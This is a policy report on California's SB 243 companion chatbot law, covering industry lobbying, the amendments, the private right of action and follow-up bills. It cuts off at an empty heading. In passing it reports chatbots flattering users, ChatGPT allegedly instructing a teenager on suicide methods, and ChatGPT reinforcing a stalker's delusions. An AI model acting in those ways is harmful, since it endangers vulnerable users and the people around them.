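# How the Tech Industry Lobbied on SB 243, California's Companion Chatbot Law

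## The bill and the organisations that lobbied on it

Senate Bill 243 (SB 243) is a California law on companion chatbots, which are AI systems that give human-like answers, can meet a user's social needs and can keep up a relationship over several conversations. Steve Padilla, a Democratic state senator from San Diego, introduced the bill in January 2025, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 13 October 2025. It places safety duties on every operator, meaning anyone who makes a companion chatbot platform available to users in California, and it allows people harmed by a violation to sue. The technology industry's trade associations, which lobby on behalf of member companies, opposed the bill for most of its passage, but several accepted it after the legislature cut it back.

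### Why Padilla introduced the bill

Replika and Character.AI are the usual examples of a companion chatbot. *Companion chatbots* (2025), an analysis by staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a July hearing, distinguishes them from general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini because their makers openly market them as companions. A user typically picks a ready-made personality or designs one, and a subscription of $10 to $20 a month buys more control over its appearance, traits and voice. Replika users must pay to make the chatbot a partner or spouse. Some companion chatbots send unprompted messages such as "I miss you" to users who have gone quiet. The staff put Character.AI's audience at more than 20 million people, who spend an average of about two hours a day on it, a figure they took from a statistics website.

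People also use general-purpose chatbots for company, so the distinction between these and companion chatbots is less clear than the marketing suggests. The same staff cited a survey of 1,000 ChatGPT users in which only a small group treated the chatbot as a companion, but that group reported more loneliness and less social contact than the rest. The survey cannot show whether the chatbot made people lonely or lonely people sought it out. The staff worried about both kinds of chatbot because of sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with whatever they propose. They noted that OpenAI rolled back part of a GPT-4o update in 2025, four days after release, because the model had become too flattering.

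The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2025) reproduces Padilla's argument that companion chatbots are "uniquely addictive", that children are the most exposed to them and that the law had fallen behind. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in 2024 after forming a romantic attachment to a Character.AI chatbot. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and campaigned for the bill alongside Padilla. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, killed himself in April 2025 after long exchanges with ChatGPT. According to court filings, ChatGPT had instructed him on methods. His parents are suing OpenAI.

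Raine died after Padilla had introduced the bill, so his death did not prompt it. But in a letter to fellow legislators on 27 August 2025, the Office of Senator Steve Padilla (2025) cited the case as a reason to keep general-purpose chatbots within the bill's scope, since people regularly use them as companions whatever their makers intended. Padilla was also thinking of social media. He told the journalist Cristiano Lima-Strong that lawmakers had "missed a window" to regulate it when it first spread.

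### The bill from January to July 2025

Padilla's first draft was much narrower than the bill the industry later fought. The January text, which CalMatters' *SB 243* (2025) reproduces along with every later version, defined a chatbot as a "user-created character" that could hold open-ended dialogues and seemed to have its own personality. That wording fits Character.AI, where users make the characters, much better than it fits ChatGPT. The ban on unpredictable rewards protected only minors, and the draft included no right to sue. Operators would have had to report how many minors with detected suicidal thoughts went on to attempt suicide or die by it, which few companies could have counted.

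Padilla rewrote most of this in two rounds of amendments, on 24 and 28 March. He dropped the requirement that a user create the character, extended the ban on rewards to users of every age, and removed the count of attempts and deaths. He added a suicide protocol and a private right of action, which lets individuals sue over a violation without waiting for a public official to act. He also added the definition that remains at the core of the law. It defines a companion chatbot as an AI system with a natural-language interface that gives adaptive, human-like responses and "is capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by showing human-like features and sustaining a relationship across multiple interactions. The only exception at this stage was for bots used purely in customer service. General-purpose chatbots came within reach of the bill because the definition depends on what a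 system can do, regardless of how its maker markets it.

By July an operator would have had to do the following:

- take reasonable steps to stop a companion chatbot from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or after an inconsistent number of actions, and from encouraging more engagement, usage or responses;
- notify the user at the start of every interaction, and at least every three hours while it continued, that the chatbot was artificially generated and not human;
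- keep the chatbot from engaging with users at all unless a protocol was in place for those who expressed suicidal thoughts or self-harm, with a referral to a hotline or crisis text line, and publish the details of that protocol;
- report every year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how often it had detected suicidal ideation among users and how often a chatbot had raised the subject, leaving out all personal information;
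- submit the platform to regular audits by an independent third party and publish a summary of the results;
- warn users that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors.

A person who suffered "injury in fact" from a violation, meaning a concrete harm that is actual or imminent, could sue the operator for a court order, legal fees, and damages. Damages were the greater of the person's actual loss or $1,000 per violation.

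Most of these duties were already in the text that the Senate Judiciary Committee heard on 8 April. The committee's staff found that the bill did not require the auditor to be independent, and that it sent the annual reports to the Department of Health Care Services without saying what the department should do with them. Padilla fixed both problems. An amendment of 21 April redirected the reports to the Office of Suicide Prevention and told the office to publish the data, and an amendment of 3 July made the auditor independent and the audit summaries public. The bill that the industry objected to that summer was therefore stricter on reporting and audits than the version heard in April.

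### The path to signature

The bill won every vote by a wide margin, and its opponents' gains came through changes to its wording. The Senate passed it 28–5 on 3 June 2025, after three committees had approved it with no votes against. Three Assembly committees then approved it: Privacy and Consumer Protection on 8 July (11–1), Judiciary on 15 July (9–1) and Appropriations on 29 August (13–1). On 4 September the Assembly adopted amendments that removed the audits and narrowed several duties. It passed the amended bill 59–1 on 10 September, and the Senate accepted the changes 33–3 the next day. The bill went to Newsom on 22 September, and he signed it three weeks later.

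Another bill from the same session, AB 1064 by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have barred companies from offering companion chatbots to children unless the products were "not foreseeably capable" of conduct such as encouraging self-harm or engaging in sexual exchanges. The legislature passed both bills, but Newsom vetoed AB 1064 on the day he signed Padilla's SB 243.

### Who the organisations represent

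TechNet led the coalition against SB 243. In a letter on a later Padilla bill, TechNet (2026) described itself as a network of technology chief executives and senior executives with 100 member businesses, from startups to some of the world's best-known companies, in fields including AI, e-commerce and the gig economy. *Newsom Sides with Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff* (Lima-Strong, 2025) named Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic among TechNet's members at the time of the signing.

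The Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA) is a Washington-based association of technology and internet companies. On 8 July it announced that it was testifying against the bill that day before the Assembly privacy committee (CCIA, 2025). The California Chamber of Commerce represents employers across the state's economy, including technology companies. The Civil Justice Association of California is a business-backed group that campaigns for limits on civil lawsuits, so its interest in SB 243 was presumably the private right of action.

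Three other groups belong to the wider industry lobby. Chamber of Progress is a technology trade group. *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills* (Lima-Strong, 2025) listed Google, Apple and Amazon among its funders. The American Innovators Network was then a new coalition of AI startups and entrepreneurs, driven by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the startup incubator Y Combinator. It presented itself as the voice of "Little Tech", in contrast to the large companies behind the older associations. The Software and Information Industry Association (SIIA) represents software, data and publishing businesses.

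According to state disclosure filings cited by Lima-Strong, TechNet and Chamber of Progress each reported spending nearly $200,000 to lobby the California legislature in the first half of 2025, while CCIA reported $60,000 and the American Innovators Network $40,000. All four lobbied on both SB 243 and AB 1064. The totals cover every bill on which each group lobbied, so the amount spent on SB 243 alone is unclear, and they exclude the decisive weeks of August and September. Common Sense Media, the children's advocacy group that sponsored AB 1064, reported more than $94,000 over the same six months.

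### Registered positions

Organisations that want their view of a bill on record file a position with the California legislature, and legislative staff list these positions in the analyses they write before hearings and floor votes. Four of these lists cover the period from spring to final passage. Two are in the committee analyses already mentioned, and the other two are in the Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *Companion chatbots* (2025) and the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *Companion chatbots* (2025).

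| Registered as opposed | 8 April | 8 July | 15 July | 10 September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TechNet | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| CCIA | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| California Chamber of Commerce | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Civil Justice Association of California | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Electronic Frontier Foundation | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) is a non-profit that defends civil liberties online, not an industry body. It opposed SB 243, arguing that the ban on rewards, the suicide protocol and the warning about minors would all fail under the First Amendment. The staff probably left the EFF off the 8 July list by mistake, since it appears on the lists before and after.

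The September list is dated the 10th, six days after the Assembly amended the bill, but printed beneath it is an EFF argument against the ban on unpredictable rewards, which the amendments had deleted. An organisation may therefore appear on the list only because it had not withdrawn an earlier letter. CCIA, for example, remained registered as opposed even though its staff had begun to speak more favourably of the bill in public.

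An organisation listed as opposing the bill may have thought it too weak. CalMatters lists the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group critical of large technology companies, as opposing SB 243. The group had supported the bill but dropped its support because it thought the September amendments had gutted it.

Chamber of Progress, SIIA and the American Innovators Network are on none of the four lists, but disclosure filings show that Chamber of Progress and the American Innovators Network were active on the bill. The American Innovators Network stated its opposition in a letter to Newsom, which it sent after the legislature had finished, too late for any committee's list.

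No chatbot company registered a position either. That includes the makers of Character.AI and Replika, the two products that legislative staff used to explain what a companion chatbot is, as well as OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. TechNet's letters opposing SB 243 are not enough to show that members such as OpenAI or Anthropic opposed it. Its July letter opened "On behalf of TechNet and our members", which covers about 100 businesses, and a law on companion chatbots may have mattered very little to many of them. An association may adopt a position because a few members press for it while others go along or privately disagree, and the letter would be worded the same either way. Membership shows that a company helps to pay for the lobbying, but only a statement or filing of its own would establish what it wanted from the bill.

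A company's absence from the lists does not show whether it supported the bill, opposed it or had no interest in it. A company can talk to legislators in private, or leave the lobbying to an association so that its own name stays off the record. The documents are evidence only of the positions of the associations that signed.

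## Objections to the definition and the duties, and what was changed

TechNet and its allies opposed the July version of the bill in a single letter. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reprinted the letter in their analysis for the 8 July hearing and answered every objection except the one to private lawsuits. The coalition called the notices, reports and audits unnecessary for general-purpose chatbots, and most of its objections would have been resolved if the legislature had excluded those products from the bill.

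### The definition of a companion chatbot

The coalition argued that general-purpose models did not belong in the bill because they were "significantly less likely to cause confusion" about whether they are bots. It also called the definition vague, asking what it means to "meet a user's social needs" and whether a model does so when it plays the interviewer in a mock job interview. It also asked whether a model can "sustain a relationship" simply because it can draw on a user's earlier queries.

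CCIA added tutoring and customer service to the list of everyday tools that the bill might cover. The customer-service example was weak because the bill already exempted bots used only for that purpose, though the bill could still cover a bot with a second function. A week later Robert Boykin, TechNet's executive director for California and the Southwest, told the Assembly Judiciary Committee that the definition would cover Google Gemini and perhaps education software. According to the Daily Journal's *Lawmakers advance AI, online safety bills amid free speech concerns* (2025), he also said TechNet completely agreed with the bill's intent.

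The privacy committee's staff rejected the premise that the bill was mainly about people mistaking a machine for a human. They wrote that its main concern was the harm that can follow when a user forms an emotionally significant relationship with a chatbot, which can happen even when the user knows it is a machine. They cited a New York Times profile of a woman who had told ChatGPT to play an inattentive boyfriend and then fallen in love with it, and concluded that covering general-purpose models was "essential". One profile cannot show how common such attachments are, but the definition depends on what a system is capable of, which a few clear cases are enough to show.

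The staff answered the vagueness objection with psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs, which includes a need for belonging that people usually satisfy through friends, partners and family. They read the definition as covering chatbots that take the place of a core relationship, which a mock-interview tool would not typically do. This reading is sensible, but it appears only in the committee analysis, not in the bill. The bill's definition depends on what a system can do, whereas the staff wrote about what a chatbot is designed or used to do. California courts may consult committee analyses when a statute is ambiguous, but they do not have to adopt the staff's reading.

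The staff's answer on memory was less helpful. They said the definition was right to include recalling past conversations because that is how real relationships develop. They did not say how much recall it takes to form a relationship, though a tool that remembers a user's name is very different from one that remembers a year of private conversations.

The legislature kept the core definition but exempted particular products. It could have followed New York, whose 2025 law refers to a chatbot's ability to retain a user's history and to start conversations unprompted. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025) calls California's definition slightly broader because it mentions neither ability. In 2026, after SB 243 became law, the California Broadband & Video Association opposed another chatbot bill that borrowed the SB 243 definition. The Assembly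 Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded the association's request to use New York's definition instead.

### Repeated notices and the 2018 bot law

In April, the Senate Judiciary Committee quoted TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce as calling it "unnecessary" to keep reminding users of a general-purpose model that it was an AI. By July, the coalition was also arguing that a 2018 law, SB 1001, already required bots to disclose their identity, and CCIA agreed.

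SB 1001 requires much less than that. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Judiciary explained that it applies to people who use a bot with intent to mislead others about its artificial identity, in order to encourage a purchase or influence a vote. It would rarely apply to a chatbot that keeps a lonely user company. The privacy committee's staff replied, much as they had on scope, that SB 243 also addressed emotional entanglement, which SB 1001 does not.

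The September amendments kept a notice but limited it to cases where a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the chatbot was human. They kept the reminder every three hours only for users whom the operator knows to be minors. These changes gave the coalition most of what it wanted, since it had argued that people seldom mistake a general-purpose chatbot for a person. The new test is hard to reconcile with the staff's reasoning, because the woman in the New York Times profile had set up the role-play herself and would probably receive no notice. After the signing, advocates complained that the "reasonable person" test invites disputes over a vague definition, according to Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025).

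### Audits and annual reports

The coalition said that audits and annual reports would impose "significant costs" on general-purpose models without making users much safer, but it gave no figures. The privacy committee's staff replied that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already had systems to detect suicidal users and direct them to help. The staff assumed that these companies therefore already counted such cases, but this assumption did not cover smaller operators. The staff accepted that audits might have a cost, but thought it worth paying so that companies "aren't grading their own homework".

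The amendments deleted the audits and the public summaries of their results. Operators must still report every year, but only from 1 July 2027. They must give the number of crisis referrals they issued in the previous calendar year, instead of the number of times they detected suicidal ideation and the number of times a chatbot raised the subject. That last number was the only one that measured the chatbot's own conduct. Operators must also describe their protocols for handling suicidal users and for stopping chatbots from responding with suicidal content. A count of referrals misses the worst failures, in which a chatbot overlooks a suicidal user.

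Staff of the California Legislature (2025), in an updated floor analysis of the amended bill, described the change as replacing audits with self-reporting. But the July bill already included self-reporting, so the amendments removed the outside audits without replacing them. They did add a requirement to measure suicidal ideation by "evidence-based methods", but the Future of Privacy Forum points out that the law does not define the phrase.

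Cost was not the only argument for rewriting the reports. The Assembly Judiciary Committee's staff had warned that they might amount to compelled speech. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court had blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and moderated controversial content. The staff thought SB 243's reports more limited and the state's interest in preventing suicide compelling, but they noted that Padilla wanted to refine the wording. He told the committee on 15 July that he was willing to keep working on the First Amendment concerns. It is doubtful whether the new wording is much safer. Operators now have to describe their own policies on suicide-related content, which resembles what the court objected to in *X Corp.*

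### Warnings about minors and age checks

Last, the coalition objected that a warning to minors would force platforms to "know with certainty" which users were minors, and that age verification was costly and intrusive. The privacy committee's staff answered that the bill contained no such duty. It required operators to warn all users that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors, which they can do without asking anyone's age.

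The staff were right about the July text. The objection may have been left over from Padilla's January draft, which did require a warning to minor users and their parents, according to the bill versions on CalMatters. He had changed this to a warning for all users by the end of March.

Age became a real issue only with the September amendments, which created duties toward any user the operator "knows is a minor". The operator must tell that user that they are talking to an AI and remind them at least every three hours to take a break. It must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct. The law does not require operators to find out who is a minor, so the industry avoided mandatory age checks. An operator may therefore be better off not knowing, as advocates complained to Axios. How far ignorance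 protects an operator is unsettled, but the Future of Privacy Forum suggests that it may depend on what data the operator collects and on AB 1043, another 2025 California law, which sets up a system for establishing users' ages.

### The July bill and the enacted law compared

Newsom signed the 4 September text without further amendment, as a comparison with the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) confirms, so one column of the table covers both the September amendments and the law. The last column compares the result with what TechNet's coalition and CCIA asked for in July.

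| Provision | July text | 4 September text and enacted law | Industry request and outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core definition | Any AI system capable of meeting a user's social needs | Same | Exclude general-purpose models and clarify the terms: refused |
| Notice that the chatbot is not human | All users, at the start and every three hours | All users, but only if a reasonable person would be misled; every three hours for known minors | End periodic reminders for general-purpose models: partly granted |
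| Knowledge that a user is a minor | No duties depended on it | Triggers AI disclosure, break reminders and limits on sexual content | No compulsory age checks: granted, though the July text had none |
| Ban on unpredictable rewards and on encouraging more use | Reasonable steps required | Deleted | No request in the letter or CCIA's statement |
| Independent audits | Regular, with a public summary | Deleted | Remove: granted |
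| Annual reports | Detections of suicidal ideation, and times the chatbot raised it | Crisis referrals and protocols, from 1 July 2027 | Remove for general-purpose models: partly granted |
| Exemption for business tools | Customer service only | Also business operations, productivity and source analysis, internal research and technical assistance | Leave out everyday tools: partly granted |
| Exemption for video games | None | Bots that keep to the game and cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexual conduct | No request in the letter or CCIA's statement |
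| Exemption for smart speakers | None | Stand-alone devices that neither sustain a relationship nor tend to elicit emotional responses | No request in the letter or CCIA's statement |

The legislature also refused to treat SB 1001 as sufficient, since SB 243 keeps its own notice requirement. But the industry gained three changes that neither TechNet's letter nor CCIA's statement had requested. One was the end of the ban on rewards, which the Electronic Frontier Foundation had opposed. The associations may have raised all three points privately or in later letters, but the July documents do not show this.

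The amendments weakened some duties but strengthened or added others. The July version of the bill required operators to have a protocol for responding when a user expressed suicidal thoughts. Under the final law, the protocol must also aim to prevent the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, including when the chatbot raises the subject. The amendments also added limits on sexual content for users the operator knows are minors.

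### Four products under the enacted definition

Replika clearly meets the definition because it talks like a person, remembers its users and sells them a relationship, and no exemption applies. Its operator needs a suicide protocol, must warn that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors, and must file reports from 2027. But the operator may not have to tell adults that they are talking to a machine, because someone who has just chosen a chatbot's appearance and personality from a menu is unlikely to mistake it for a human.

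ChatGPT is very probably covered as well. It converses fluently, can carry information from one conversation to another, and has users who treat it as a partner or confidant. OpenAI could claim the exemption for productivity and analysis, but that exemption applies to a bot used "only" for the listed purposes, and the public uses ChatGPT for far more than those. A company that built an internal research assistant on the same model would have a much stronger claim. The Future of Privacy Forum expects continuing uncertainty about general-purpose tools, but the committee's explanation leaves little doubt that its staff meant to include them.

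The mock-interview tool with memory is a harder case because no exemption clearly covers job practice. It gives adaptive, human-like responses and can recall last week's session, so whether the law covers it depends on whether it is capable of meeting social needs. If it only asks interview questions and comments on the answers, it probably is not, and the privacy committee's staff said much the same. If it runs on a general-purpose model and will discuss the user's loneliness between questions, the operator faces more legal risk. *California's Chatbot Bill May Impose Substantial Compliance Burdens on Many Companies* (2025), from the law firm Crowell & Moring, similarly includes "study buddy" chatbots that give students emotional support among the products that could qualify.

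In *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities*, three of the firm's lawyers, VonCannon, Ferraro and Canter (2025), imagined a virtual concierge on a hotel's website that books rooms, chats, remembers returning guests and tries to keep them talking. They thought its main purpose probably fell under the customer-service exemption, but that its friendliness and memory might mean it was no longer used "only" for that. A plain booking assistant is exempt. Even without the exemption, the chatty version would be covered only if it were capable of meeting a guest's social needs, and remembering that someone likes a sea view falls far short of providing Maslow's sense of belonging. Law firms that sell compliance advice also have some reason to stress the risk. The article wrongly dated all the requirements to July 2027, although only the reporting requirement starts that late.

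### Who shaped the September amendments

The public evidence shows who took part in the discussions but not who wrote each change. Two people briefed on the matter anonymously told Lima-Strong that the amendments were made in consultation with Newsom's office. Padilla confirmed that he had been working "very collaboratively" with the office and said he needed the governor's signature to get any protections at all. The office declined to comment on the bill. Industry groups praised Padilla for working with them to tighten the language.

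None of this shows who wrote any particular clause. For example, Amazon sells smart speakers and benefits from their exemption, but no available document shows that it asked for it. The governor's office may have wanted some of the cuts for its own reasons, and Padilla had a constitutional motive for changing the reports.

The legislature's September analyses are also weak evidence of what TechNet thought of the amended bill. In their first floor analysis of it, legislative staff still quoted TechNet's complaint about third-party audits, which the amendments had just removed (California Legislature, 2025). They dropped that complaint from the updated version but kept an objection to missing the "required three hour interval" for notices, which by then applied only to known minors. They also kept the coalition's sentence calling the definition too broad "despite recent amendments". That sentence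 did not refer to the September changes, because it also appears in the letter quoted on 8 July, two months earlier.

### Why Tech Oversight withdrew its support

The Tech Oversight Project's withdrawal came in a letter to Padilla on 7 September from Sacha Haworth, executive director of its state arm, Tech Oversight California. Haworth (2025), in *SB 243 Remove Support*, gave four reasons:

- the amendments cut back the notices, set the "lowest possible bar" for protecting minors from sexual content, and let operators ignore users' ages;
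- they exempted video games and smart speakers such as Amazon's Alexa devices;
- they removed the independent audits;
- they delayed the reports until July 2027.

Haworth's complaints about audits and reporting are accurate, but her others need qualification. The July bill had no rule on sexual content, so the new rule, though modest, was an addition. The exemptions are narrower than the letter implies. A game character that can discuss self-harm is not exempt, nor is a speaker that builds a relationship with its owner. Her four reasons did not include the deletion of the ban on unpredictable rewards, which was the only duty aimed directly at addictive design.

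She feared that a weak law would give parents a false sense of protection and that other states would copy it. She called the bill "worse than doing nothing" in a remark quoted in KFI AM 640's *Advocates Criticize Changes to AI Chatbot Safety Bill* (2025). That is hard to reconcile with the text, which kept the suicide protocol and the right to sue. The remark makes more sense as a political judgement that passing a weak bill would make a strong one harder to pass.

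Other supporters withdrew for similar reasons. Lima-Strong obtained letters showing that Common Sense Media and the California branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics did so within days of the final vote. The paediatricians warned that the bill risked becoming an "empty gesture" unless lawmakers restored key protections, including the audits. Mothers Against Media Addiction, a parents' advocacy group, also dropped its support and blamed "dirty tricks" by technology groups.

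## The objection to lawsuits by users

TechNet's coalition also objected to the private right of action, which lets users sue, but the legislature left it unchanged in the September 2025 amendments. Such lawsuits are the only means of enforcement that SB 243 itself provides. The law sets no civil penalties, as the Daily Journal pointed out, and gives the attorney general no enforcement role.

### What a plaintiff must show and can win

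Under SB 243, any "person who suffers injury in fact as a result of a violation" may sue. A plaintiff must therefore show that the operator broke one of the law's duties and that the breach caused the plaintiff a concrete harm. Because "person" is broader than "user", a bereaved parent might try to sue over their own loss, but it is unclear from the text whether they could.

A plaintiff who proves all of this can obtain an injunction (a court order telling the operator to comply), legal fees, and either their actual loss or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. If one violation led to $300 of counselling bills, for example, the plaintiff would receive $1,000. The fees matter most in small cases, since few lawyers would otherwise take on a claim worth $1,000. SB 243 also leaves other legal claims in place, so a family can sue the same company for negligence or over a defective product.

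Whether a user could sue depends partly on what counts as an injury. The Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025), written for the 15 July hearing, traced the term "injury in fact" to federal constitutional law. Committee staff thought that self-harm, a worsened mental illness or a diagnosable psychological injury could qualify. For example, a chatbot might fail to give a crisis referral to a user who then has a mental health episode. A user could not sue merely because a disclosure was missing.

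### The case for a single enforcer

The coalition's July letter, which staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reprinted, called private lawsuits "an overly punitive method of enforcement". It argued that an operator might have to pay for a trivial fault, such as a glitch that stops a chatbot from showing a notice at the three-hour mark. It also said private suits were prone to abuse and encouraged companies to settle out of public view. The coalition wanted a single enforcer, such as the attorney general, because it expected more consistent results, judgments other businesses could learn from, and a regulator companies could ask for guidance.

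The Judiciary staff's reading answers much of the glitch example. A missed notice would break the law, because the duty to give one has no exception for honest mistakes, but a user who came to no harm would have no claim. Courts do not have to follow the staff's reading, but the text supports it, because the words "injury in fact" would be redundant if every violation counted as an injury. The coalition could still reply that an operator must pay lawyers to get a weak case dismissed. SB 243 awards attorney's fees to injured plaintiffs but has no such provision for an operator that wins.

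The complaint about confidential settlements is less persuasive, because no company has to sign one and companies often want the secrecy. The coalition's complaint about guidance is stronger, because SB 243 gives no official the job of explaining its undefined phrases, such as "evidence-based methods", so operators have to wait for court rulings. But the legislature could have met that concern by adding a public enforcer and keeping private suits. An attorney general has many laws to enforce and would probably bring only a few cases. If nobody else could sue under SB 243, an injured user whose case the attorney general didn't take would have to rely on general law.

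At the July hearing, Padilla admitted that the state's courts were "on the verge of collapse" but said there needed "to be a remedy here that is specific to this harm", according to the Daily Journal. That is a reason to have a remedy, but it doesn't explain why users should be the ones to pursue it. The best reason is probably that a family who sues could recover money for medical bills, while public enforcers usually seek penalties and court orders.

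The Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025) described the cost to the courts of hearing the new cases as unknown but potentially significant, depending on how many people sued and how long each case took. Its one firm figure was that a courtroom costs about $1,000 an hour to run. At that rate, a five-day trial with six hours in court each day would cost the public about $30,000, or thirty times the minimum award for one violation.

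### A skipped reminder for 10,000 minors

Suppose that in 2026 a software fault makes a companion chatbot skip one three-hour reminder for 10,000 users whom the operator knows to be minors. (The example is set in 2026 because SB 1119 repeals this reminder duty and, according to *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027.) If a court counts one violation per user, the operator has broken the law 10,000 times. The amount it owes depends on how many of the minors can show that the missing reminder injured them.

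| Minors who prove an injury caused by the fault | Minimum damages |
|---|---|
| All 10,000 | $10 million |
| 20 | $20,000 |
| None | $0 |

The operator would also owe legal fees in the first two cases, and actual losses could raise the totals. If each of the 20 users proved $50,000 in treatment costs, the operator would owe them $1 million. Users who could not prove an injury could not obtain an injunction either.

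On the Judiciary staff's reading, the $10 million outcome is unlikely. Most teenagers who miss one reminder will not suffer a harm that a court would recognise as concrete. Even a teenager who was harmed would have to show that the reminder would have made a difference, which would be hard if they had dismissed two others that evening. The staff expected nearly everyone with a valid claim to have lost far more than $1,000. If they were right, lawsuits over a few serious injuries are a greater risk to an operator than thousands of small awards.

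Courts would have to settle several of these points, including whether distress that falls short of a diagnosable condition is enough. They would also have to decide what "per violation" means. If each missed reminder counts separately, a fault that skipped three per user would raise the minimum award from $10 million to $30 million, but the minimum would shrink if the whole fault counts once. Another question is whether the minors could bring a class action, since each must prove their own injury. The Future of Privacy Forum reported that the right to sue had drawn attention because it might lead to large damages claims. How large they could be depends mostly on these questions.

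### What the September amendments did to the right to sue

When the Office of Senator Steve Padilla announced that the legislature had passed the bill, it still listed the private right of action among the bill's main features. The industry had lost the argument over who should enforce the law, but it gained indirectly from the amendments, which left users with fewer violations to sue over. For instance, the three-hour reminder now applied only to known minors, so the coalition's glitch could affect far fewer people.

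Deleting the ban on unpredictable rewards and on encouraging more use probably mattered more. An adult who had become dependent on a chatbot could have sued under that ban, and none of the remaining duties covers that harm as directly.

### SB 300 and strict liability

Within days of SB 243 taking effect in January 2026, Padilla proposed tightening its rule on sexual content by replacing the text of SB 300, an unrelated bill on conflicts of interest. SB 243 requires operators to "institute reasonable measures" to prevent such content from reaching known minors. The amended text, posted on the bill-tracking website GovBuddy (*SB 300*, 2026), removed those three words, leaving a duty to "prevent". It also extended the rule from images to all sexually explicit material, including "facilitating the exchange" of it.

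The California Chamber of Commerce and CCIA joined TechNet's *SB 300 (Padilla)* (2026), a letter of 9 January to the chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee. They argued that nobody had yet enforced SB 243, so there was no evidence that it needed changing. They also argued that the phrase "facilitating the exchange" was vague. Their main legal objection was that a duty to prevent content, combined with private lawsuits, would create "a de facto strict liability regime". Under strict liability, a company is responsible for a harm even if it took every reasonable precaution, whereas under negligence the injured person has to show that the company was careless. The associations warned that an operator could be liable for a single piece of content whatever safeguards it had in place, even though AI systems are probabilistic and no filter works every time.

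The associations' description of SB 300 as strict liability was fair. If a chatbot's filters blocked 99,999 of 100,000 requests for sexual images but it produced one for a 15-year-old, the teenager would have to show under SB 243 that the operator's measures were not reasonable, and the filters' record would be the operator's best defence. Under SB 300, that record would not be a defence. The teenager would have to prove an injury under either version, but this is consistent with strict liability, which also requires harm and causation. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 300 (Padilla)* (2026) agreed that operators would be liable "regardless of the measures they take". The committee's staff answered that if the risk to companies was really so great, "it raises significant questions about the safety of these products for minors".

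The associations complained that strict liability under SB 300 would treat companies with extensive safeguards the same as companies with none. That is true of any single case, but over time a careful company would produce less prohibited content and face fewer lawsuits. California courts already apply strict liability to defective products, but plaintiffs in those cases must show a defect. SB 300 would have gone further by requiring plaintiffs to show only that the prohibited content appeared and caused harm.

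Supporters of SB 300 thought the existing standard was too easy to meet. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 300 (Padilla)* (2026) quoted the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, an advocacy group, which wanted operators to "actually prevent" such content. Senator Steve Padilla's office argued in a press release that companies "simply saying they've made reasonable efforts" was not good enough. This understates SB 243, under which a court would judge for itself whether the measures were reasonable. The California branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics praised SB 300 for covering operators that should have realised a user was a minor, but the bill required "actual knowledge". The official summary printed with the bill contained the same error and may have been the paediatricians' source.

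The Senate passed SB 300 by 38–0 on 26 January, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Senate Approves Limits on AI-Generated Sexual Content* (2026). The bill cleared its last Assembly committee 13–0 in August but never reached a vote of the full Assembly. CalMatters' *SB 300* (2026) records that Assemblymember Cecilia Aguiar-Curry had it moved on 30 August to the inactive file, a list of bills with no vote pending. It was still there when the session ended.

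The associations got the result they wanted, but no public evidence shows that their letter caused it. Padilla's other bill, SB 1119, is a likelier explanation. Its enacted text, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), deletes the clause that SB 300 would have rewritten and keeps the "reasonable measures" standard in its own rules on what chatbots may do with children.

### Lawsuits since January 2026

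No lawsuit under SB 243, and no ruling on it, was publicly known by early December 2026, although a complaint in a county court can easily go unreported. The best-known cases against chatbot companies rest on older law. In April 2026 a woman suing as Jane Doe alleged that ChatGPT had reinforced the delusions of a man who was stalking her. Her *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026) accuses OpenAI of negligence, strict product liability and unfair competition, and none of its six counts is under SB 243. The law would have fit her case poorly because none of its duties addresses the danger a user may pose to someone else.

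In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal group that brings cases against technology companies, announced three more suits against OpenAI in San Francisco, at least one over the death of a 15-year-old. The group describes them as negligence cases, but they could also include a claim under SB 243.

SB 243 may be too new to have produced many cases, since it took effect in January 2026 and presumably does not apply to earlier conduct. In a case about a death, the $1,000 minimum adds nothing to what a family could win for negligence. SB 243 could still help the family by setting a definite duty, such as the suicide protocol, and by covering their legal fees. The coalition predicted suits over trivial glitches, and these have not appeared so far. That is weak evidence against the prediction, because the coalition also predicted that operators would settle such claims confidentially, in which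 case the public would probably not know about them.

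## Positions after the amendments, at signature and in 2026

The September 2025 amendments divided the trade associations over SB 243. The main ones all opposed AB 1064, the stricter bill on children's use of companion chatbots. CCIA and Chamber of Progress came to favour SB 243 as an acceptable alternative, while TechNet and the American Innovators Network continued to oppose both bills, Lima-Strong reported after the signing.

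### The split over SB 243

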